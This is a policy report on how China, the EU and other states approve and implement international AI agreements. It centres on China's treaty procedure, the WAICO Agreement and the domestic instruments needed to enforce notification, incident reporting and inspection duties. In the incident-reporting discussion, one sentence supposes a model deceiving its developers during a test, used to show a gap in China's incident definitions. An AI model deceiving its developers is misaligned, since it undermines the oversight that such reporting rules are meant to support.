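# Approving and implementing an international AI agreement in China, the European Union and other major states

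## What happens between signing an AI agreement and enforcing it

An international AI agreement is a written commitment between governments about how they, and the companies on their territory, will develop or use AI systems. Some of these agreements are treaties, which bind the states that join them under international law, while others are political statements with no legal force. A treaty normally applies to a company or laboratory through the state where it is located. That state must first consent to the treaty, often after its legislature approves it, and then give it effect in domestic law so that officials can order developers to comply and punish those that refuse.

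Both stages take time, and a treaty can stall in either. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and twenty months passed before any signatory ratified it. China, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and India each have their own rules about who decides and in what order, but the process is broadly the same in all of them.

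### Treaties and non-binding arrangements

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which states agreed in 1969 and the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office printed in 1980, sets the general rules for making treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so a "convention", a "protocol" and an exchange of letters can all be treaties. The title is still a clue to what the governments intended. States often choose the word "declaration" to show that they do not intend to create binding obligations, as the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) explains, though the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 later became binding as customary law.

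Much AI diplomacy has produced non-binding texts. The political declarations listed in the Council of Europe's explanatory report on the AI treaty (2024) include the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and the G7 leaders' statements of the same year on their "Hiroshima AI Process". Ministers can agree on such a text at a summit and act on it the next day, skipping nearly all the steps below. Two governments could start sharing reports of AI incidents under a memorandum within weeks. But a government that ignores a non-binding text breaks no treaty, and the text gives regulators no new powers, so it could not force a company to admit foreign inspectors.

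### The steps in order

A treaty begins with negotiation, which ends when the negotiators adopt a text. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, adoption requires the agreement of all participating states, or of two-thirds of those voting at an international conference. Stoyanova (2025) reports in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that a committee on AI held ten plenary sessions on the Council's treaty while a drafting group worked in confidence. The positions of individual states are still secret. A legislature that must approve the text, or a court that must interpret it, therefore has no record of what the negotiators wanted and has to rely on the explanatory report.

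Signature comes next and fixes the text as authentic. A treaty can provide that signature alone binds a state, but where the treaty requires ratification, signature shows only a willingness to continue the process, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. From the moment it signs, however, a state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. A government would probably breach this duty if it signed an inspection treaty and then rebuilt its main laboratory to keep inspectors out, but probably not if it carried on as before.

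Domestic approval is a state's internal decision to permit ratification. International law does not prescribe who makes it, and it may fall to a parliament, a standing committee, a cabinet or some combination. Other states can generally assume that the approval was properly given. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can ratify without showing any special authority. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot invalidate its consent to a treaty by arguing that its government skipped a required domestic step, unless the violation was manifest and concerned a domestic rule of fundamental importance.

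In ratifying a treaty, a state declares to the other parties its "consent to be bound", normally by depositing a document with whoever keeps the treaty. The equivalent term for the EU is conclusion. News reports often say that a parliament has "ratified" a treaty when it has only approved it. Even after that approval, the state is not a party if the government never deposits the document.

Even then the treaty may bind nobody, because it enters into force only when its conditions are met, typically a minimum number of ratifications. If the treaty sets no conditions, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound. In the meantime, states can agree to apply all or part of it provisionally, and a state can end provisional application for itself by giving notice that it will not join. Unless a treaty provides otherwise, it does not apply to acts completed before it entered into force,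 so it would not cover a training run that a company finished the week before.

Implementing legislation turns the state's duties into domestic rules. Although it is listed sixth, a careful government often gets it passed before ratifying, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a party from invoking its internal law to justify a failure to perform a treaty. A state that lacks the necessary statute on the day the treaty binds it is in breach, even if the cause is a deadlocked parliament.

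Enforcement is the last step. Within a country, a regulator or prosecutor acts against a company. States have weaker means of enforcing the treaty against each other. They can negotiate, use any dispute procedure the treaty contains and, after a material breach, suspend or terminate the treaty.

### The Framework Convention

The Council of Europe's AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, aims to make activities across the life of an AI system fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, according to the text that the Council of the European Union published as *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024). Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures on matters such as transparency, accountability, privacy and risk management, and must have an independent body to oversee compliance. The treaty excludes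 national defence and largely excludes research on systems not yet available for use, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private actors, each party must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". By the end of June 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed 21 signatories, most recently Albania, and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026.

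The choice states have over private actors was a retreat from early drafts, which covered AI activities by both public and private bodies. Stoyanova traces the removal of that language to the draft of July 2023. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, had always held that private actors should be covered. Norway has declared that it will take the first option and Ukraine the second, but it is hard to tell how much the two differ in practice. Stoyanova finds them difficult to distinguish, since even the second obliges a state to do something about the risks.

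The treaty is not in force, since it needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members. Some web pages report otherwise. Werner (2024), in *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, added an update in August 2025 to the effect that the treaty had passed its threshold, with ratifications by the United Kingdom, France and Norway among others, and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. That is wrong. The Council of Europe itself counts one ratification, the EU's, and France does not appear in the Dutch list even as a signatory in its own name. (The same Council of Europe page describes all G7 members as signatories, which works only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy.)

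Britain and Japan have signed the treaty, but China, South Korea and India have not. Because those three did not help draft it, they could join only by invitation, after it enters into force and with the unanimous consent of its parties. States signed a separate treaty, the WAICO Agreement, in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

### The example agreement

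The Framework Convention is a poor test of what a state can deliver, because a government can satisfy much of it with laws it already has. A stricter agreement would expose the differences between legal systems, and the example agreement is one invented for that purpose. No government has proposed it. It has five duties:

- (A) Developers notify their government before they train a model above a threshold set in an annex.
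- (B) The parties report serious incidents to one another within 72 hours.
- (C) International inspectors may enter data centres and laboratories, including those that governments run.
- (D) A committee of the parties may revise the annex.
- (E) Breaches carry penalties.

Duty A applies before a model becomes a product, a period the Framework Convention mostly does not cover. Duty C extends to the state's own facilities, where secrecy laws are strictest. Duty D may be the hardest to approve, though it looks administrative, because it would let a committee change what companies must do without a new ratification. A legislature may well ask what exactly it is approving. By contrast, under the Vienna Convention's default rule an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, and the Framework Convention is stricter, since no amendment takes effect until every party has accepted it.

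### Monism, dualism and direct application

In a monist state, an approved treaty becomes part of domestic law without a separate statute, while in a dualist state it has no domestic effect until legislation implements it. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee said that many civil law countries follow the first pattern and that common law systems, including Canada's, follow the second, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

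History explains most of the differences between countries' treaty rules. *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law* (Cope, Verdier and Versteeg, 2021) traced the rules of 108 countries over nearly two hundred years and found that a few models arose in Western Europe, spread through colonial rule and usually outlived it. Deliberate design, for instance to make a country's promises more credible abroad, explained little. A state is therefore unlikely to change its system for one AI treaty. But *International Law in National Legal Systems* (Verdier and Versteeg, 2015) also found some change over time. States had become more likely to give treaties direct effect, while also requiring legislative approval in advance for more kinds of treaty. In states that have done both, parliament argues over a treaty earlier, when it votes on ratification rather than when it considers an implementing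 statute.

The two labels are rough, and they don't settle whether a court or an authority can use a particular provision as a rule in its own right. Lawyers call this direct application, and it matters more to a developer than the labels do. A treaty can be part of a monist state's law and still contain provisions that no judge could apply, because they are too vague or depend on an institution that nobody has set up. A clause exempting foreign inspectors from visa fees could work from the first day, but a judge could not decide much from a clause that only requires "adequate transparency".

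### Why duties on developers need domestic law

Treaties bind their parties, which are states or bodies such as the EU. The Framework Convention, as Stoyanova stresses, regulates what states do. It affects private companies only through the obligations that states have taken on. Suppose the example agreement addressed developers by name and a monist state approved it. Duty A would then be law in that state: developers must notify their government before training a large model. But companies trying to comply would not know which ministry to notify, how far in advance, or what to include in the notice. No official would be responsible for checking compliance either, so a company that ignored the duty would have little to fear.

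Inspection is harder because a data centre is private property, and its owner can ordinarily turn visitors away. The law must give inspectors a right of entry, specify whether they need a warrant, and authorise the police or a regulator to help them if the owner refuses. Inspectors may also see source code or customer data that the company may have a legal duty to keep confidential, so the law must release the company from that duty and penalise inspectors who pass on what they learn. An executive order might be enough to let inspectors into a government laboratory, unless a secrecy statute prevents it.

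Duty B gives governments 72 hours to report a serious incident, but a government cannot report an incident it has not heard about. Domestic law therefore has to make companies report sooner, perhaps within 24 hours, and has to define a serious incident clearly enough for an engineer on a night shift to recognise one. Under Duty D, a statute that copies the training threshold from the annex will be out of date as soon as the committee revises the threshold. The legislature can avoid this, if the constitution allows, by referring to the annex as amended from time to time or by letting a minister update the figure by regulation.

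Penalty provisions are the least likely to work when applied directly. A clause such as "Breaches carry penalties" specifies no offence, maximum fine or court. In legal systems that require the law to define a crime and its punishment in advance, courts will not convict anyone under that clause alone, and a regulator that relied on it to impose a fine would probably lose on appeal.

Carrying out an agreement does not always require a new statute. States have wide freedom in how they meet their international obligations and need the legislature only for some of them, according to the Leiden University study *The implementation of international law in the national legal order*. The Council of Europe reads "adopt or maintain" in the Framework Convention to mean that existing laws may be enough, and it accepts administrative and even voluntary measures for the private sector. When the EU ratified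 the treaty, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors through an existing law, its AI Act of 2024, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Voluntary measures would not be enough for the example agreement, because a company can withdraw from them. Existing law would help only where it already contains the specific power needed. A state whose regulator receives incident reports from developers may need only to permit the regulator to send them abroad, whereas a state in which no authority has the power to enter a data centre has to pass a new law first.

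## Getting an AI agreement approved in China

China's government negotiates and signs treaties, but it cannot ratify important ones until the legislature agrees. The full legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), meets only once a year, so its permanent body, the NPC Standing Committee, decides at its own sessions, which are normally held every two months. The Communist Party leads both the government and the legislature, and ministries must report treaties that involve vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee beforehand. The Standing Committee approved an AI treaty, the WAICO Agreement, in November 2026, less than four months after China signed it.

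### Who does what

The Constitution gives the Standing Committee power over "the ratification or abrogation of treaties and important agreements" (translation from CYRILLA, an online collection of digital rights law). Most of the detail is in a short statute, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties, 1990). The State Council, China's cabinet, added more detailed rules by decree in the Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties, which took effect in January 2023.

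Under the 1990 law, the Foreign Ministry, or another ministry working with it, recommends negotiations and drafts a Chinese version of the treaty, and the State Council decides whether to go ahead. For an AI agreement, the other ministry might be the industry and information technology ministry or the science ministry. If the talks force major changes to the Chinese draft, the revised version must return to the State Council. One department of the Foreign Ministry both concludes treaties and coordinates China's compliance with them, according to the ministry's *The Department of Treaty and Law*, so the officials who negotiated an AI agreement would probably also hear about it if a company refused to cooperate.

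The 2023 measures add checks before signature. Lawyers in the ministries concerned must review the text and consult the Ministry of Justice if they find that it contradicts Chinese law or China's existing treaty obligations, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). The measures also set time limits for several steps, including starting negotiations and requesting an instrument of ratification, according to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties (2022)* (2022).

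Local governments cannot conclude treaties without special authorisation. Shanghai, for example, could not make its own treaty with WAICO, the new AI organisation that will have its headquarters there. Hong Kong and Macao have somewhat more say, because the Foreign Ministry normally asks their governments to comment on multilateral treaties. But if a treaty concerns diplomacy or defence, or must by its nature cover all of China, the State Council notifies them that the treaty will apply to them. An agreement on inspecting data centres would probably have to cover all of China, because companies could otherwise avoid inspection by training their models in Hong Kong.

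The measures also require ministries to report a treaty to the Party's Central Committee before China concludes it if the treaty involves vital national interests in fields such as politics, the economy or security. This duty to report does not formally give the Party a veto, but it is hard to imagine the State Council signing a treaty that the Party leadership opposed, since all of China's foreign affairs work is under the Party's centralised and unified leadership under Article 5 of the Foreign Relations Law (the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国对外关系法*, 2023). The same law bars treaties that contradict the Constitution. It was the first Chinese statute to settle how treaties relate to the Constitution, according to an opinion from the legislature's constitutional office, 宪法室's *关于对外关系法草案合宪性涉宪性问题的研究意见* (2024).

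After signature, the Foreign Ministry sends the treaty to the State Council, either directly or through the lead ministry. The State Council examines it and refers it to the Standing Committee. If the Standing Committee approves, the President ratifies the treaty "in accordance with" its decision, so he has no legal discretion. The vote alone does not bind China, because the President must still sign the instrument of ratification, the foreign minister must countersign it, and the Foreign Ministry must deposit it with the treaty's depositary.

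### Which treaties need a vote

Article 7 of the 1990 law requires a Standing Committee decision for six categories of treaty:

- political treaties, such as treaties of peace or friendship
- treaties on territory and boundaries
- treaties on judicial assistance and extradition
- treaties that contain provisions inconsistent with Chinese laws
- treaties whose parties have agreed that they require ratification
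- other treaties that require ratification.

Agreements outside these categories take one of two shorter routes.

| Route | Agreements covered | Decision after signature | Final formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification | The six categories in Article 7 | NPC Standing Committee | President signs the instrument and the foreign minister countersigns |
| State Council approval | Other agreements for which the State Council or the parties require approval | State Council | Premier or foreign minister signs the instrument |
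| Filing | All remaining agreements | None | Ministry files the agreement with the State Council, or registers it with the Foreign Ministry if a ministry concluded it in its own name |

Requiring a vote on treaties inconsistent with Chinese laws stops the government from using a treaty to get around a statute. The Chinese text, which prevails over the English translation, is slightly broader because it covers treaties with provisions "different" from Chinese laws. But "laws" here most naturally means statutes passed by the NPC or its Standing Committee. The State Council and its ministries can rewrite their own regulations, so a treaty that conflicts only with a regulation would not need a vote on this ground. This matters for AI because many of China's AI rules are ministerial regulations.

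The 2023 measures specify ten types of treaty that the State Council must review and submit to the Standing Committee. Xinhua's report does not list them. A State Council decree cannot narrow a statute, so the ten types presumably describe the statute's six categories in more detail, including the open-ended last one.

The approval procedure also depends on how a treaty lets states join. If China joins a multilateral treaty it did not sign (accession), the Standing Committee decides for treaties in the Article 7 categories and the State Council decides for the rest. China would follow this procedure if the parties to the Framework Convention invited it to join. Some multilateral treaties let states join by "acceptance", and Article 12 leaves that decision to the State Council alone. The 1990 law does not resolve which body decides when a treaty allows acceptance but conflicts with a Chinese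 statute. A cautious government would probably seek the Standing Committee's approval.

### Sorting the example agreement

The example agreement would almost certainly need a vote. Treaties with inspections and penalties normally have a ratification clause, which is enough by itself to bring the agreement under Article 7. Without that clause, the inspection duty (C) would probably still bring it under Article 7, because foreign inspectors in a government laboratory could see material that China's secrecy law protects. The agreement would also go to the Party's Central Committee, since it concerns security, the economy and relations with other major powers.

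The notification duty (A) and the 72-hour incident reports (B) might not need a vote if negotiators put them in a separate agreement that required only "approval". If neither duty conflicted with a statute, the State Council could approve that agreement itself, perhaps within weeks, and the inspection treaty could follow later. Splitting the agreement would save time in Beijing, but other governments might not want to accept the easy duties before they knew whether China would accept inspections.

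Duty D, which lets a committee of the parties revise the annex, is more difficult. Article 19 of the 1990 law requires China to amend a treaty by following the procedure it used to conclude it, with the necessary changes. If a new training threshold counts as an amendment, it would have to go through the ministries and the State Council and then wait for a Standing Committee session. Sessions are usually two months apart, so China could miss a 30-day deadline even if nobody objected.

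The alternative reading is that the Standing Committee accepts future changes when it approves the agreement, because the text already includes the power to revise the annex. A new threshold would then implement the treaty rather than amend it. The 1990 law has no rule for treaty bodies that revise annexes, so either reading is possible. The Standing Committee could settle the matter in its decision approving the agreement by authorising the State Council to accept technical changes and requiring a new vote for any change that conflicts with a statute. Negotiators could help by giving each party a few months to object before a revision takes effect.

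### The WAICO Agreement

The Chinese government proposed a world AI cooperation organisation on 26 July 2025, according to the state-run international channel CGTN (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Representatives of 29 other countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the same day, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). With China, that makes 38 founding members, the number the Foreign Ministry now gives.

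The Standing Committee dealt with the agreement in a single session. Members met on 2 November (Xinhua, *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京举行*, 2026). On 4 November the Council of Chairpersons, the senior members who steer the Standing Committee's work, heard a report on the deliberations and reviewed a draft decision (Xinhua, *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations*, 2026). The Standing Committee voted on 6 November with 154 members present. Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京闭幕* (2026) reports that the decision passed but does not give the vote count.

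The NPC Standing Committee's decision, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is one sentence long. It approves the agreement that the government's representative signed in Shanghai, attaches no declaration, and does not identify which Article 7 category required a vote. The most likely is the category for treaties whose parties have agreed on ratification, although the Foreign Ministry's account of the signing mentions neither a ratification clause nor the number of ratifications needed for entry into force.

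On the day of the vote, President Xi Jinping signed six presidential orders, five to promulgate laws and one to announce the removal of a minister, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). None concerned the WAICO Agreement. The President ratifies a treaty by signing an instrument of ratification, not an order, so the lack of an order does not indicate delay. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described China as the first country to ratify, according to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). He presented the speed as proof that China, as the organisation's initiator and host, was committed to getting it running. The report does not mention whether China had deposited its instrument.

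China has approved at least one other treaty faster than the WAICO Agreement, which took sixteen weeks. On 30 May 2025 it signed the convention that established the International Organization for Mediation (IOMed), which helps to settle international disputes, and the Standing Committee approved it about four weeks later, in late June. Part of the difference may be due to the calendar, since a treaty signed shortly before a session can reach the Standing Committee sooner. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, nevertheless called China's response the fastest possible, saying that AI governance could not wait.

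China can also limit a commitment when it approves an agreement, as it did with the mediation convention. According to IOMed, the Standing Committee relied on two articles of the convention to declare in its decision that China would not submit its World Trade Organization disputes to the new body. China might try something similar with the example agreement, for instance by declaring that inspectors may not enter military laboratories. Whether it could would depend on the agreement's text, so negotiators who want inspections everywhere should make sure the text rules out such declarations.

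Neither case is a good guide to how China would treat a strict AI agreement. China proposed the AI organisation, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. The Foreign Ministry describes an organisation that promotes cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI, and mentions no duties for developers, inspections or penalties. The ministries therefore had little reason to object, but they would have several reasons to oppose an agreement that let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

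### The AI incident channel with the United States

China's most direct AI arrangement with the United States did not go through this procedure. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They announced this in separate statements, and China's was a single page with few details. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, but the article mentions no written agreement for the AI channel.

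The channel therefore appears to be a non-binding arrangement. The 1990 law covers treaties, agreements and other documents "of the nature of a treaty or agreement", and parallel press statements are none of these. No Standing Committee vote was necessary, and the leaders could settle the matter within one visit. But if an AI system caused a serious incident in China and the government said nothing for a week, it would break no treaty, whereas under Duty B it would be in breach after 72 hours.

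In November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, though neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It is unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for that month took place.

The two governments could make the channel binding without involving China's legislature. A Chinese ministry can conclude an agreement in its own name on matters within its powers, but it must refer matters of major importance to the State Council. An incident channel with the United States would surely be such a matter. If the agreement did not require ratification and did not conflict with any Chinese statute, China could finish the process by registering it with the Foreign Ministry.

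### Whether the vote is a formality

*중국 조약체결 절차법의 주요내용*, an overview of the 1990 law by Korean legal researchers, found that China does appear to follow the ratification procedure, including the Standing Committee's vote, at least in form. It also observed that the Party holds all state power and the NPC has no opposition party, so nobody should expect the NPC to act like South Korea's National Assembly. A 2022 amendment to the Standing Committee's rules of procedure, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于修改《中华人民共和国全国人民代表大会常务委员会议事规则》的决定*, likewise commits the committee to uphold the Party's leadership while keeping to its legal powers and procedures.

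The history of the WAICO Agreement supports the sceptics. Xi, who also leads the Party, announced the organisation's creation at a conference in July 2026, months before the Standing Committee voted. Wang, who signed for China, sits on the Party's Political Bureau. By November a refusal would have embarrassed Xi in front of 37 other governments. The Standing Committee also considered the agreement in a five-day session that covered several new laws, amendments to 15 others and many appointments. The real decision must have come before the signing, and perhaps before the government made its proposal in 2025.

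The Standing Committee can reject a bill, but it very rarely does. In April 1999 a bill to amend the Highway Law fell one vote short of the majority it needed, and the Standing Committee did not pass a version until that October. That dispute was about fuel taxes, not a treaty that the country's leader had announced to the world.

Treaties that stall in China usually do so before any vote. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 and still has not ratified it, nor has it ratified the nuclear test ban treaty, which it signed even earlier. The government can leave a treaty unratified for decades without a public defeat and without having to explain why. Conflict with domestic law can also delay a treaty. China signed the Marrakesh Treaty, which eases copyright restrictions for blind readers, in 2013, but the Standing Committee approved it only in 2021, after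 amending the Copyright Law to accommodate it.

For an AI agreement, the chance of a no vote in the Standing Committee matters much less than the chance that it never reaches a vote. A ministry that feared inspections would have its best opportunity to object during drafting and legal review, when it could argue that the text conflicts with Chinese law or threatens security. If the Party leadership overruled the ministry, approval could follow within weeks. If the leadership was undecided, China might sign and then do nothing, and other governments would find it hard to tell a slow review from a refusal.

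Little of those earlier stages is visible to outsiders, because the government does not normally publish ministries' legal reviews or their reports to the Central Committee. Much more becomes public around the vote. Xinhua covers the meetings, the Standing Committee publishes its decision, and the 1990 law requires it to print the treaty in its official gazette, which often includes explanatory documents. *Rules of Procedure of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress*, a page on NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature, lists an explanation of the draft 2022 amendment to those rules and two reports on the deliberations, but no vote count.

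An article in *The Diplomat*, highlighted by NPC Observer, found that China's legislature had adopted more and more bills since 2020 without announcing them beforehand. A foreign government waiting for China to approve an AI agreement might therefore hear nothing for months, and then learn that the Standing Committee would vote on it that week.

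## Turning an agreement into enforceable rules in China

Approval by the Standing Committee lets China join a treaty, but it does not by itself give any ministry power over a developer. The Constitution sets out who ratifies treaties but has no rule on their effect in domestic law, so China fits neither the monist nor the dualist label well. Courts apply some treaties directly in commercial disputes, but a regulator generally needs a Chinese statute or regulation to give a company orders, and regulators would have to carry out most of what an AI agreement required.

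### The status of treaties in Chinese law

For decades, China's closest equivalent to a general rule on applying treaties was a clause in the 1986 General Principles of the Civil Law. In civil matters with a foreign element, it gave treaties priority over conflicting Chinese laws unless China had made a reservation. The clause lapsed in January 2021, when the Civil Code replaced the General Principles without an equivalent. Courts and academics then called for clearer rules, according to the Supreme People's Court's announcement, which Du and Yang (2024) translated in *Promulgation of the Interpretation of the Supreme People's Court on Several Issues*.

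The Supreme People's Court (2023) filled the gap with an interpretation that took effect on 1 January 2024. Four statutes, on maritime law, negotiable instruments, civil aviation and maritime traffic safety, already had treaty clauses. The interpretation extends their approach to all other civil and commercial cases with a foreign element, so treaties again prevail over domestic law, except where China has made reservations. But Article 7 of the interpretation bars courts from applying a treaty if this would harm China's sovereignty, security and public interest.

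This would do little to help enforce an AI agreement. The court's announcement describes civil and commercial treaties as governing relations "between equal subjects", such as two companies in a contract dispute. A regulator that orders a developer to report a training run is not the developer's equal, and a challenge to the order would be an administrative case. Companies could make some use of Article 4, which lets a court enforce treaty terms that the parties have written into their contract, even if the treaty does not yet bind China. For example, a cloud provider could require a foreign customer to follow the agreement's notification rules. But only the provider could sue over a breach, and it might choose not to for fear of losing the customer.

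The best guide to how Chinese judges would treat an AI agreement in administrative cases is the Supreme People's Court's approach to the rules of the World Trade Organization. When China joined in 2001, it undertook to carry out those rules by amending its laws and passing new ones. In 2002 the court instructed judges hearing trade cases against the government to apply Chinese laws and regulations. If a provision had two reasonable readings, they were to choose the one consistent with China's international obligations. A judge reviewing a fine on an AI developer would probably do the same, so a regulator could use the agreement to support its reading of an ambiguous Chinese rule, but would still need a Chinese rule on which to base the fine.

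The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 didn't settle whether treaties outrank statutes either. Article 30 commits the state to perform its treaties in good faith, and Article 31 requires that their implementation not harm sovereignty, security or the public interest. An official could cite Article 31 to turn away an inspector, but under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, China could not use its domestic law to justify breaching the agreement. Negotiators who expect this argument should write a narrow security exception into the agreement itself, so that China has less room to rely on a broad one in domestic law.

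### Statutes, regulations, rules and standards

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out who may make which rules. It ranks the Constitution above statutes, and statutes above regulations and ministry rules, but does not rank treaties. This law and China's laws on standards and administrative penalties leave four main ways to implement an AI agreement.

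| Instrument | Who issues it | What it can add | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | NPC or its Standing Committee | Crimes, detention, and any new duty or power | Usually three readings |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | New duties, licences and substantial fines | Cannot create crimes or contradict a statute |
| Ministry rule | One or more ministries | Detailed procedures and small fines | New duties need a basis in a higher rule |
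| Mandatory national standard | State Council or a body it authorises | Technical requirements, such as how to measure computing power | Penalties come from other laws |

Article 11 of the Legislation Law reserves some matters for statute, including crimes and their punishment, restrictions on personal freedom, the expropriation of private property and "matters concerning state sovereignty". This last category could well cover foreign inspectors exercising powers on Chinese soil. The legislature can authorise the State Council to regulate part of a reserved matter before a statute is passed, normally for no more than five years, but it cannot delegate the power to make rules on crimes or detention.

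A statute usually goes through three readings at separate sessions of the Standing Committee, which takes at least four months if sessions are two months apart. A narrow amendment with broad support can pass after one reading. The State Council can issue regulations faster because it needs no vote in the legislature, although it normally has to publish a draft for comment.

Ministries can act faster still, but under Article 91 they cannot add to the obligations of citizens or companies without a basis in a statute or a State Council regulation, decision or order. A brief State Council decision directing a ministry to carry out the agreement might be enough for many of the detailed rules.

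### The example agreement under current AI rules

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also supervises the internet. The CAC and six other bodies issued interim measures on generative AI in July 2023. Companies whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the CAC.

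Duty A, notification before training, looks similar to the existing filing requirement but starts earlier. The 2023 measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude developers that offer no such services. A company could therefore train a very large model for its own use without filing anything under them. The CAC already has the staff and the filing system but lacks a rule that applies before training and a threshold that triggers it.

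The CAC probably could not add that rule alone. The Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 to "strengthen legal accountability in cybersecurity" (Zhao, 2026). The amendment added an article on AI under which the state supports research and strengthens risk monitoring and safety oversight. That article puts no specific duty on developers, so it is a weak basis for a notification rule, and a State Council regulation would be safer.

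China's domestic deadlines are already short enough for Duty B, the 72-hour incident reports. Under CAC measures in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report the more serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour, and most other network operators within four. But these rules cover harm to networks and data. If a model deceived its developers during a test without damaging any system, the company could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. The CAC would need a wider definition of an incident, and the government would have to name an office to check reports for state secrets and send them abroad.

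Under the export controls on AI technologies that China proposed in October 2026, a report explaining how a controlled model failed might itself count as an export of technology. The final rules should therefore exempt reports that a treaty requires. The controls would not replace a duty to notify the government of training within China, because they would regulate only what leaves the country.

Chinese law falls furthest short on Duty C, inspection. Existing rules let Chinese regulators inspect providers of generative AI and require them to explain their training data and algorithms, but do not let foreign inspectors into data centres. Because matters of state sovereignty are reserved for statute, the cautious course would be to pass a statute that gives foreign inspectors a right of entry and names the ministry that would escort them. If time were short, the Standing Committee could authorise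 the State Council to regulate inspections for a trial period.

China could handle Duty D, which covers revisions of the annex, by putting the training threshold in a mandatory standard or a ministry rule, which officials can change without returning to the legislature. It has already used a mandatory standard to specify how companies must label AI-generated content.

The penalties available (Duty E) depend on the legal instrument that creates them. The amended Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for the gravest breaches of network security, but those breaches do not include training a model without notice. A 2021 State Council notice generally caps fines created by ministry rules alone at 100,000 yuan, which is trivial compared with the cost of a large training run. Prison sentences would require a change to the Criminal Law. The Standing Committee can amend that law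 between the NPC's annual sessions, as long as the amendment does not conflict with the law's basic principles.

### Prospects for an AI statute

A general AI law would be the tidiest way to close these gaps, but one does not seem imminent. The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for the year, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 15 bills carried over from earlier sessions and 19 for a first reading, none of them an AI law. The "healthy development" of AI appears only among projects for study and drafting, which the Standing Committee will consider "depending on circumstances". The April 2026 version left this unchanged, and Xinhua named no AI statute among the laws adopted at the November session that approved the WAICO Agreement.

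The plan also lets the Standing Committee add bills to carry out decisions of the Party leadership, including on new technology and national security. If the leadership wanted an AI agreement, the Standing Committee could therefore add a bill to implement it, even if the plan did not list one.

### Antarctica

On the day it approved the WAICO Agreement, the Standing Committee also adopted China's first statute on Antarctica, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on Antarctic activities and environmental protection* (2026). China had joined the Antarctic Treaty 43 years earlier, in 1983, as the Turkish news outlet Harici notes.

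China still regulated Antarctic activities in the meantime. UNEP's *Provisions on Administration of Environmental Protection of Antarctic Activities* summarises a set of 19 articles that China made to carry out the Antarctic treaties. The articles cover expeditions, tourism and fishing, among other activities. Separate permit rules for scientific expeditions show the weakness of this approach, because they contained no fines and no specific penalty for going without a permit. Inspectors could order people to stop breaking the rules, and the ocean authority could withdraw a permit obtained by deception or bribery and order its holder to leave Antarctica.

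The bill's second draft, from June 2026, was much tougher. Anyone operating without a permit would face a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan or, in serious cases, up to 1 million yuan and a ten-year ban on applying for one. The draft also set fines for obstructing inspections. According to Xinhua, the adopted law also includes penalties, along with permits and inspections led by the Foreign Ministry. Xinhua's report does not give the penalty amounts.

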